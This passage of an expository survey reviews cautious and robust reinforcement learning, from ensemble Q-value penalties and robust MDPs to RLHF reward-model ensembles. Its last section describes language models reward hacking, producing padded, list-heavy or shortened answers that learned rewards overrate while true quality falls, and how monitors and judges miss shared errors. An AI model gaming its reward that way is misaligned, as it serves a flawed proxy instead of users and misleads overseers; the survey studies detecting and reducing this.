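The result does not show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues say that the dynamics models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. The result also doesn't count against caution in general, since RAVL uses cautious estimates of poorly known values. But it does change what a high D4RL score means, because a penalty can raise scores on Hopper for a reason unrelated to the lucky hits and missing falls of the earlier experiments. The canoeist's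 program has no edge-of-reach states, since Bellman iteration on a table updates every state in every round.

The results of Luis and colleagues fit this account. Their recursion helped most on Hopper, somewhat on Walker2d and hardly at all on HalfCheetah, the robot on which training with the true model did little damage. Taking the lower of two Q-values worked about as well as the recursion, even though it ignores uncertainty about the dynamics.

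### Whether the networks must be independent

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that how a program calculates the penalty on Q-values can make a large difference, so holding the values down is not all that matters. They used ensembles of Q-value networks without a dynamics model. Each network learns to match a target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Many programs compute one cautious target, such as the mean of the networks' predictions minus their standard deviation, and train every network on it. Alternatively, each network can use its own prediction of the next state's value in its target, and the program subtracts the standard deviation only when it chooses actions.

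With separate targets, a network that overrates a later state also overrates the states before it, so the networks' disagreement about later states carries back to earlier ones, as it does when Hans samples whole models. A shared target removes those differences at every step. The researchers proved that, for very wide networks, a shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus for some actions. This happened in 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems with linear models.

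The two versions of their program differ by only two lines of code, so the ablation is unusually clean. On the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d data, four networks with a shared target of mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as separate targets, but its scores fell on 7 of 12 data sets when the ensemble grew to 64. Both kinds of shared target failed completely on the harder maze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal.

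| Maze data set | IQL (best earlier method) | 4 separate networks | 64 separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that the quality of an uncertainty estimate matters, not just the presence of a penalty. It applies mainly to the mazes, where the program has to combine pieces of many routes. On the three simpler robots, going from 4 to 64 separate networks made no noticeable difference. RAVL uses a shared minimum and works well on those robots, which does not contradict the failures in the mazes.

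Even with separate networks, the standard deviation is hard to interpret as a probability. The best caution weights were 4 and 8. If the standard deviations were accurate and the Q-values normally distributed, the true value would have only about a 0.003% chance of being more than 4 standard deviations below the mean. That much caution should be unnecessary, so the networks' estimates probably differ much less than they should.

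The penalty was also not always enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed a further term that lowers the value of actions unlike those in the data, both on Hopper and Walker2d and on data from a narrow range of behaviour, such as expert demonstrations. Networks trained only on good actions have no basis for predicting what bad ones do. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

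### Tuning on the answer

Each maze result above uses the best of several combinations of settings for that maze, chosen by running the policies in the simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) argues that this common practice makes most published comparisons unreliable. Offline learning is supposed to need no trial runs, yet many researchers try numerous settings in the target simulator and report the best, often without saying how many trials they used. Methods with more settings, and researchers with more computing time, get more chances at a good result.

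The researchers propose a test that counts the trials used to choose a policy. For each method, they fix a range for every setting in advance, keep it the same for all data sets, and train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges. They then simulate an engineer who has eight of these policies and a limited number of trial episodes. A selection rule decides which policy to try next and finally picks the one that looks best. That policy's true average score is the result. Repeating the procedure 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of trials.

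A cautious method that is sensitive to its caution weight can look excellent after thousands of tuning trials and poor after five. An engineer working with a turbine cares about performance after only a few trials. Jackson and colleagues cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who varied the number of trials and concluded that simply imitating the data, which requires almost no tuning, beat all the other methods they compared.

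Methods that learn a dynamics model have often had the further advantage of being given the simulator's exact rule for when an episode ends, so the model doesn't have to learn it from data. A plant operator usually could not supply such a rule. Jackson and colleagues call the practice unrealistic, but kept it in their own tests to make the results comparable. They also found that most of the methods they examined had been tested on only two groups of D4RL tasks, so even a gain measured after fair tuning may not extend to other problems.

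By this standard, the comparison by Luis and colleagues is stronger than most. They kept the caution weight at 1 on all 12 data sets instead of tuning it for each. This probably lowered the cautious versions' scores somewhat, but it means their gains did not come from tuning on individual data sets.

### Adapting instead of staying cautious

All the cautious policies so far act on the uncertainty that remained when training ended. But a deployed program keeps observing, and its observations may soon show which of the plausible models is true. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a policy should use these observations.

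Suppose a program chooses between two machines ten times. The familiar machine always earns 6. The new one earns either 10 every time or nothing every time, and both are equally plausible given the data. The new machine is worth 5 on average, so the standard approach always chooses the familiar one and earns 60. A cautious policy does the same. An adaptive policy tries the new machine once, then stays with it if it earns 10 and switches to the familiar one if it earns nothing. It collects 100 in the first case and 54 in the second, an average of 77.

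An adaptive policy chooses actions based on the history of observations and actions, not just the current state. In effect, it treats the true model as a hidden part of the state and updates its beliefs with each observation. Ghosh and colleagues show that maximising the average return over the plausible models generally requires an adaptive policy, and that a cautious policy which looks only at the current state can do arbitrarily badly by that measure. In the example, the cautious policy's disadvantage grows with the number of uses.

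*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to this idea, arguing that a program should keep several hypotheses about the environment instead of treating every untried action as bad. It cites a result by Ni and colleagues (2026) that adaptive policies do strictly better than static ones in bandit-like problems, where a program chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like the two machines.

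The theoretical case is strong, but it concerns the average return over models. Someone who wants the highest return she can promise with 90% confidence would still choose the familiar machine, which guarantees 60 instead of 54. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the best adaptive policy exactly is usually infeasible in larger problems, so practical methods have to approximate it. And the program can only identify the true model if its hypotheses include something close to it, which may not be the case when every network in an ensemble has learned the same lucky hit.

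The case for static caution is mostly experimental. It scores well on average on robot benchmarks, but those scores don't show that an adaptive policy would do worse. The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a failed trial of the new machine meant a loss of more than 34, trying it would lower the average return below 60, and the best adaptive policy would avoid it too. The two approaches may therefore lead to the same decision on a turbine, where one bad action can cause lasting damage.

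## Tests in which the environment changes after training

The tests so far evaluate a policy in the environment that produced the data, or in an exact copy of it. But a real turbine changes as its blades wear, its sensors drift and its fuel varies. Many researchers therefore call a policy robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. To test this, they train a policy in the nominal environment, freeze it, alter the environment and measure the return.

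### Altering the environment

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, alter simulated walking robots in three ways:

- To imitate faulty sensors, they add normally distributed noise to every number in the state before the policy receives it.
- To imitate faulty actuators, they replace the policy's action with a random one in a set share of steps.
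- To imitate changed physics, they multiply each physical parameter by its own random number between 1 − δ and 1 + δ at the start of each episode.

Researchers repeat such a test for several sizes of change and plot the return against the size. The curve of a good policy starts high and falls slowly. Papers often summarize the curve with one number, such as the mean return over all the changes, the percentage drop in return from the smallest change to the largest, or the lowest return.

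Policies can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these numbers is used. The table gives returns on Walker2d under changed physics, averaged over five seeds. PPO is a standard method, and the other two columns show versions of it that guard against a set of possible models. One uses a large set throughout training, and the other starts with a small set and enlarges it during training.

| Size of change δ | PPO | Large fixed set | Growing set |
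|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 444 | 1,440 |
| 0.3 | 915 | 393 | 1,078 |
| 0.4 | 715 | 339 | 870 |
| 0.5 | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Mean | 1,013 | 389 | 1,208 |
| Drop from δ = 0.1 to 0.5 | 62% | 39% | 68% |

The policy with the large fixed set has the smallest percentage drop and the lowest return in every row. It loses little because it had little to lose. The growing set has the highest returns and the largest drop. A percentage drop therefore needs the starting return next to it. (Satheesh and colleagues included the large fixed set to illustrate excessive caution, so its low scores don't count against a well-chosen set.)

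The growing set's lead over PPO also shrinks from 390 points to 25 as the changes get larger. We would expect the lead to grow if the method helped mainly by making the policy robust to change. On this robot, the method may simply have produced a policy that walks better. On HalfCheetah, its lead stayed large, falling from 871 points to 550, while PPO's return fell by almost three quarters.

A flat curve can also mean that a policy had already failed at the smallest change tested. On the Humanoid robot, PPO's return fell by only 5% between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, from 133 to 127. But PPO scored 588 there when 10% of its actions were random, so the smallest change in physics had probably already ruined the policy. *GEM* (2026), a paper on offline learning, changed the body masses in a maze task. Every method then scored close to zero, including plain imitation of the data, and the paper draws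 no conclusion from the result.

Returns can also hide safety failures. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a policy breaks a safety limit as well as its return. In a test where a simulated drone had to follow a path under altered dynamics, the method lowered the return of a standard safe-learning program from 203 to 194 but cut the share of violations from 58% to 38%. Whether that makes the policy more robust depends on how serious a violation is.

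### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single estimated model with a set 𝒫 of allowed models. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return in whichever of these models is worst for it:

max over π of [ min over M in 𝒫 of ρ(π, M) ]

Bellman iteration needs only one change. In each round, the planner uses the allowed transition probabilities that give the lowest value:

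Q(s, a) = min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

This works if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for another. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) compare planning with such a set to a chess player preparing for the worst reply in each position separately, even if no single opponent would play all of them. A rectangular set can therefore make a planner more cautious than the real range of models requires.

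Subtracting ξσ also lowers the value of risky actions, but for a different kind of risk. Suppose a robot has used its fast gait 10,000 times and its slow gait 20 times, always on a dry floor. An engineer uses physics to estimate the reward each gait would get on a wet floor.

| | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return, dry floor | 10 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of that estimate | 0.1 | 1 |
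| Estimated return, wet floor | 2 | 7 |
| Q − ξσ at ξ = 2, from the dry-floor data | 9.8 | 6 |
| Worst case over both floors | 2 | 7 |

The planner that subtracts ξσ chooses the fast gait because there is little uncertainty about that gait's value. The robust planner chooses the slow gait because it works on both floors. The robust planner scores 2 points less than the other planner if the floor stays dry and 5 points more if it gets wet. Someone who could estimate the probability of a wet floor and cared only about the average score would choose the slow gait whenever that probability exceeded 2/7, or about 29%.

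The wet floor is in the model set because the engineer added it, and no amount of data from dry floors would have given a reason to include it.

### Setting the size of the set from a posterior

The two approaches nearly coincide when the planner derives the model set from the same data. Derman and colleagues start from a Dirichlet posterior for each state and action. Their set contains every transition distribution p whose distance from the posterior mean p̄, added up over all next states, is at most ψ. In principle, the planner chooses the smallest ψ for which

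P( Σₛ′ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| > ψ | D ) < α / (S × A)

Dividing by the numbers of states and actions, S and A, gives a joint guarantee.

The two earlier actions had 2 hits in 2 tries and 50 hits in 100, and the prior is 0.5 per outcome. With α = 0.05, each action's true hit rate may lie outside its set with a probability of 2.5%. For the rarely tried action, ψ is 1.00 and the set covers hit rates from 0.33 to 1. For the often-tried one, ψ is 0.22 and the set covers 0.39 to 0.61. The worst cases are 0.33 and 0.39, so the robust planner chooses the often-tried action. Subtracting 2.7 standard deviations from the first estimate and 2.2 from the second would give the same worst cases.

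A set of this kind shrinks as data accumulates. After 10,000 tries with 50% hits, it would cover only rates from about 0.49 to 0.51. That narrow range is right for estimation uncertainty, but it offers almost no protection if the true rate later falls to 0.40. To protect against such a change, the set must stay wide however much data comes from the training environment.

Derman and colleagues found it impractical to recompute ψ as new data arrived, so they kept it fixed. The version for neural networks uses a fixed list of 15 models instead. In one test, a simulated Mars rover crosses a 10×10 grid, and each move towards the goal has a 0.5% chance of ending the episode in failure. The 15 models had failure probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1. If the draws were uniform, the largest would be about 94% on average. A journey of 18 moves succeeds 91% of the time at the nominal rate of 0.5%,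 but almost never at 94%. The robust program learned not to approach the goal, even in the nominal environment. Its curve of return against failure rate was therefore nearly flat, but it was useless for reaching the goal.

### Adding uncertainty instead of subtracting it

To keep the rover from being too cautious, Derman and colleagues added an uncertainty bonus to the robust Q-values during training, which encouraged exploration. They compared DQN alone, with the bonus, with the model set, and with both. With only the bonus, the program did well at the nominal failure rate but was very sensitive to changes, and above a failure rate of 20% it did worse than the program with only the model set. With both, it reached the goal under nominal conditions and its performance fell less as the failure rate rose. The uncertainty estimate helped with exploration, but the protection against change came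 from the model set.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, also use uncertainty with a plus sign. They train a robot against an adversary, a second program that learns to push the robot's body in the most damaging way. Five networks estimate each Q-value, and the robot's program learns from

mean + β × standard deviation

where β falls from 1 at the start of training to about 0.19 at the end. In terms of the caution weight, ξ rises from −1 to −0.19 but never becomes positive.

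After training, the researchers removed the adversary and measured the mean return over a range of masses and friction levels. UACER beat the earlier methods on all four tasks. It also beat three pessimistic versions of itself, two that subtracted the standard deviation and one that took the lowest of the five estimates. Such pessimism had raised scores on fixed data sets. Here the adversary already makes training difficult, and Wu and colleagues argue that adding pessimism suppresses good actions.

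In a second test, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary specifically against it. The table compares UACER's average return over five seeds with the best of four earlier adversarial methods on each task:

| Task | UACER | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 335 | 111 |
| Walker | 342 | 258 |
| Hopper | 97 | 15 |
| Cheetah | 313 | 293 |

The lead on Cheetah is smaller than the reported spread between seeds. On the cart and pole, the best earlier method had a mean of 111 and a spread of 189, so it evidently worked with some seeds and failed with others. The "worst-case" returns are only the lowest that the new adversary caused, and a better adversary might have caused lower ones.

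Every pessimistic version also trained against an adversary, so the experiment shows how best to use uncertainty within adversarial training, but not what an ensemble would contribute without an adversary.

### Caution at the moment of decision

Training against an adversary requires control over the training process. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead make a finished policy more cautious. They start with MBPO, a method that learns a dynamics model and uses it to train a policy. Before each action, their program simulates several plans with the learned model. After every simulated step, it shifts the predicted state a small distance in the direction that lowers its value most. It then picks the plan that does best despite these shifts.

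The tests used a robot arm with altered damping and gearing, and a hopping robot with altered torso mass and friction, with five seeds and 20 episodes per policy. In every case, the return fell less with the planner and its setbacks than with the original policy. Running the planner without the setbacks helped show why. On the hopper, planning alone often brought no benefit, so the setbacks accounted for the gain. On the arm, planning alone helped a good deal, so part of the improvement came from extra computation rather than caution.

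Estimation uncertainty has a secondary role in this method, which is to protect the planner from errors in its own model, while the setbacks prepare it for a changed robot. When the ensemble's predictions for a simulated step differ by more than a threshold, the program cuts the simulation short. On the arm, removing this rule made the planner worse than the original policy, because it relied on predictions that had no basis.

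The radius, which sets the size of the setbacks, also matters. On the hopper, values between 0.045 and 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance declined at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius by hand until further changes no longer improved robustness. This suggests that they used the altered robots to choose it, an advantage an engineer would not have.

### What caution costs when nothing changes

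*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adds a model set to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures and concentrating on the promising ones. In one test, a gambler starts with 5 units and wants to reach 10. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked, and the planner's model of the chance of winning may be wrong.

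The chances of success are easy to calculate for two simple strategies, staking everything at once and betting one unit at a time:

| True chance of winning a bet | One bet of 5 | Repeated bets of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.9% |

If the model puts the chance of winning each bet at 0.6, making small bets is better than making a single large one. A planner that allows for any chance between 0.4 and 0.6 would make the single bet, because its success rate is at least 40%, while the rate for small bets could be as low as 12%. This choice lowers the success rate by 28 percentage points if the model was right and raises it by 28 if the true chance is 0.4.

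Dam and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off. When the planners planned for a 0.6 chance of winning, those with small model sets did best if the true chance was 0.6 or higher, and those with large sets did better if it was lower. They explain this by saying that the standard planner makes large bets and the robust ones make small bets. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because when the odds are unfavourable, the best strategy for a gambler with 5 units is to stake everything, and repeated small bets do badly.

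The other main test, Frozen Lake, seems to show that caution helps even when the model is right. A program crosses a 4×4 grid with holes, and when it slips, a random action replaces the chosen one. The table shows success rates over 100 seeds when the true chance of slipping was 30%. The two robust planners measure the distance between models in different ways.

| Slip chance in the planner's model | Standard planner | Robust, Wasserstein | Robust, chi-squared |
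|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| 10% | 41% | 68% | 65% |
| 20% | 22% | 45% | 48% |
| 30% (correct) | 10% | 32% | 35% |

With the correct model, the robust planners succeeded more than three times as often as the standard one. But the standard planner did worse as its model became more accurate, and it did best when its model left out slipping altogether. A more accurate model should not lead to a worse plan if the search works properly. Perhaps 4,000 simulated runs per decision were too few given the randomness. The robust planners may have partly made up for a weak search, so this test is poor evidence that robust planning does no harm when the model is correct, or that it protects against wrong models.

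Robust methods don't always perform worse when the environment is unchanged. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a method that trains on deliberately unfavourable simulated trajectories. In the paper's tests, it matched or beat the other methods on five unaltered tasks and generally did so as physical parameters changed. Its return still fell when the cart in one balancing task became much heavier, as did the returns of most of the other methods.

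### Shared benchmarks

Most of these papers use their own tasks and changes, which makes their results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb what the program observes, what it does, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, interference by an adversary, a change in the robot's body such as a longer torso, or an outside influence such as wind. It can occur at every step or occasionally. Existing methods often did poorly on the harder tasks, even with one type of disturbance at a time.

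The most recent benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 robust methods and 273 combinations of disturbances. On average the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both groups got much worse as the changes grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A method designed for noisy sensors can therefore help more with altered physics, so an engineer can't rely on a method's intended use when choosing one.

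Robust methods that learn by interacting with an environment also gained more over their standard counterparts than offline robust methods did. One possible reason is that some of them train in altered environments, which Chen and colleagues record for each method. Domain randomisation, for example, varies the physics at random during training, and RARL trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot. Offline methods cannot do this because their data are fixed. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training in altered environments, because several interactive methods train only under nominal physics and all of them can correct their mistakes by trying again.

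### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

A policy that allows for errors in its model may not cope with a changed environment, although Lin and colleagues assumed that RRPI's would.

With enough nominal data, the policy that maximises Q − ξσ becomes the same as the standard policy, so both react to a worn bearing or a wet floor in the same way. Any extra protection it gave with less data was a side effect of penalising uncertainty from limited data, which is a separate risk from a change in the environment.

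A cautious rule can even favour the option that is about to fail. The commuter has driven the main road 200 times, so she is very sure of its average time. If roadworks start there tomorrow, her records will still show 35 minutes with a small standard deviation, and the rule will still favour the main road over the one she barely knows.

An ensemble may also fail to detect the change. If a robot picks up a heavy load, its joint angles and speeds may stay within the range covered in training. The networks predict the next state from those values and the action, so their predictions can still agree closely even though the load has made them wrong. The predictions are more likely to differ if the change pushes the robot into postures it never reached in training.

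Caution can still help, for example when the poorly known states are also the ones that a change makes dangerous. On the 10×10 river, a canoeist who paddles back at y = 5 has no immediate risk of going over the waterfall from either x = 7 or x = 8. If the current becomes stronger by 1, the risk from x = 8 rises to 25%, while the risk from x = 7 stays at zero. A policy that avoids the edge because there is little data there therefore also has a safety margin against the stronger current. This margin comes from the layout of the river, and σ does not measure its size.

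Caution also helps when the data already include the kind of change the policy will face. Suppose engineers have measured friction precisely on ten turbines, and it varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.1. Pooling the data gives an estimate of average friction with a standard error of only 0.03, but the friction of an eleventh turbine is uncertain by about 0.105, more than three times as much. A planner that uses the larger figure allows for the new turbine's friction, provided that turbine resembles the first ten, while a planner that uses the standard error becomes overconfident as the number of turbines grows.

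When a policy has been trained in altered environments, its success under similar changes may have nothing to do with uncertainty estimates. Wan and colleagues, for instance, applied disturbances during both training and testing in some of their experiments. A fair test of caution would train policies with and without it in the same environments, then test them under kinds of change that neither has encountered. The rover experiment comes closest to this design because it tested the uncertainty estimate and the model set separately and together. But it used the estimate to encourage exploration, so the same comparison with ξσ subtracted is still missing.

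## Tests in which the reward is learned and may be wrong

In most of the tests described so far, the reward was known or came with the data. For example, a canoeist's distance from the waterfall can be measured directly. But no formula measures how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so developers often estimate helpfulness from human judgements and then train the chatbot on that estimate. The estimate may be wrong, which makes the goal itself uncertain.

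### From preferences to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, so that the differences between scores predict people's choices:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The language model is the policy, and training adjusts it to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score.

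Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, with thousands of candidate answers instead of 20 rarely tried actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result, known as reward hacking, as answers that have a high predicted reward but not a correspondingly high true value. Typical examples are repetitive or very long answers.

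### Combining several reward models

A common safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for k models with scores R₁ to Rₖ:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** mean − λ × variance

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the mean reward minus the standard deviation, which is Q − ξσ with ξ = 1 and the reward in place of Q.

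Suppose three models score a short answer and a padded one, and the first model has learned to overrate padding:

| | Model scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Padded answer | 12, 4, 5 | 7.0 | 4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The padded answer still has the higher mean, but all three cautious rules rank the short one first. The variance rule penalises the padded answer heavily, valuing it below the lowest of its three scores. The rule's choice also depends on the units of the scores. If every score were a tenth as large, λ would have to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.08 to change the choice, while the required multiple of the standard deviation would stay at 0.36.

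Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula:

−β log[ average of e^(−Rᵢ/β) ]

The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, the full formula gives the short answer 5.7 and the padded one 4.8, so the variance rule is a poor approximation when the models disagree this much.

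Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a model that added 10 points to both answers would predict the same choices but greatly increase the variance between models. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that keeps the average score of each pair of answers close to zero.

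### How researchers detect overoptimisation

Researchers need a separate measure of quality to check whether higher scores mean better answers. Coste and colleagues adapted a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that uses a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, the researchers train smaller reward models on those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy as optimisation proceeds.

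As the KL divergence grows, the predicted score normally keeps rising, while the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. Overoptimisation begins at that peak. In these tests, a method counts as robust if its gold score peaks higher or later, or does not fall at all. Like a D4RL score, the gold score is an average and usually comes from a single data set, so it is weak evidence about the worst cases.

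### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. All three rules, including the mean, achieved gains of this size. But with noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules did not.

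When the researchers trained the language model with PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The variance penalty also kept the policy away from answers on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble grew by only about 20% during training with this penalty, compared with about 2.5-fold during training on the mean.

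Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced. Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed most.

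The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the optimised answer to one from the original model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for a five-model ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score worked worse.

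But training against the better kind of ensemble still produced reward hacking. When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

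### Errors that all the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. Suppose each model's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and the uⱼ are independent. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding models reduces the second part of the error but leaves c unchanged, and c does not appear in the disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that, in training, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased reward as an ensemble with a shared bias grows.

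An ensemble of J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under 2. Optimisation can also cancel the ensemble's benefit, because choosing the best of more answers raises the limit on how overrated the chosen answer can be. Afrin and Shihab show that if the ensemble's errors are roughly normal with variance v, the best of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K). If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0.5, this limit for 100 answers is 3.0 with one model and 2.4 with five. With five models and 12,500 answers it rises to 3.4, which is higher than with one model and 100 answers.

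A shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose all three models in the earlier example give a long list 8 points. The scores would be the same whether the list is worth 8 or is worth 4 and every model overrates it by 4. In both cases, all the rules would choose the list over the short answer, and the cautious rules would do so by a wider margin than the mean because the models agree on the list's score.

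Disagreement is therefore useful against mistakes that only one model makes, such as the first model's tendency to score padding highly. Even for these mistakes it may be a weak signal. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

### Whether the judge is independent

The judge may also share the reward models' errors, in which case it will give hacked answers high scores and the test will not detect the overoptimisation.

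In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model also supplied the training labels. Its preferences were treated as correct, so the test measured how well an ensemble handles imperfect copies of them. Real raters may systematically favour long or confident answers, but such a bias would not count as an error in this experiment.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with two models. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking, which suggests that the larger reward model had learned some of the same errors as the ensembles from the shared data. They also confirmed that ensembles did better than single models.

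An independent but noisy judge, by contrast, makes the ensemble look worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the judge's scores look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Using two judges with independent errors removes this effect. The method is most credible when the judges work in different ways, such as a language model and a program that checks answers.

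### What newer comparisons add

Some recent experiments check the learned reward against correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. This happened even though the evaluators came from different model families and developers. However, one evaluator was the model being trained, and the experiment tested only averaging, without a penalty for disagreement.

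Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers instead. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. Such a penalty can catch a shared error if the overrated answers are unusual, because it does not depend on disagreement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with best-of-n sampling:

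| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model was nearly as good there and better on the two harder benchmarks. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing familiar answers than for balancing reward against uncertainty. Part of the gain may also come from the penalty favouring answers in the required format. The tests used one small language model, and the researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K.

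Too much caution about errors in a learned reward can be worse than none. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of allowing for these errors: maximising the lowest plausible reward, and minimising the largest plausible regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward under the same errors.

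Suppose the predicted rewards are 7 for the padded answer and 6 for the short one, and the errors in them add up to at most 2 points. A policy that maximises the lowest possible reward chooses each answer half the time, ignoring which one was predicted to be better. Minimising the largest possible regret still makes use of the prediction, and leads the policy to choose the padded answer 75% of the time.

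In language-model training, the regret method reached a peak gold score of 1.43. Two standard methods, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and maximising the lowest reward reached only 0.79. Each score is the highest point on its curve, so achieving it in practice requires knowing when to stop training. The peaks also don't show how far each policy's score fell afterwards.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to correct the shared errors directly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, they build uncertainty into a single reward model and use a sparse set of factors to suppress biases such as a preference for longer responses. Using a single model also avoids the extra computation of training and running an ensemble, which *UMM-RM* (2025) names as a drawback of ensembles.

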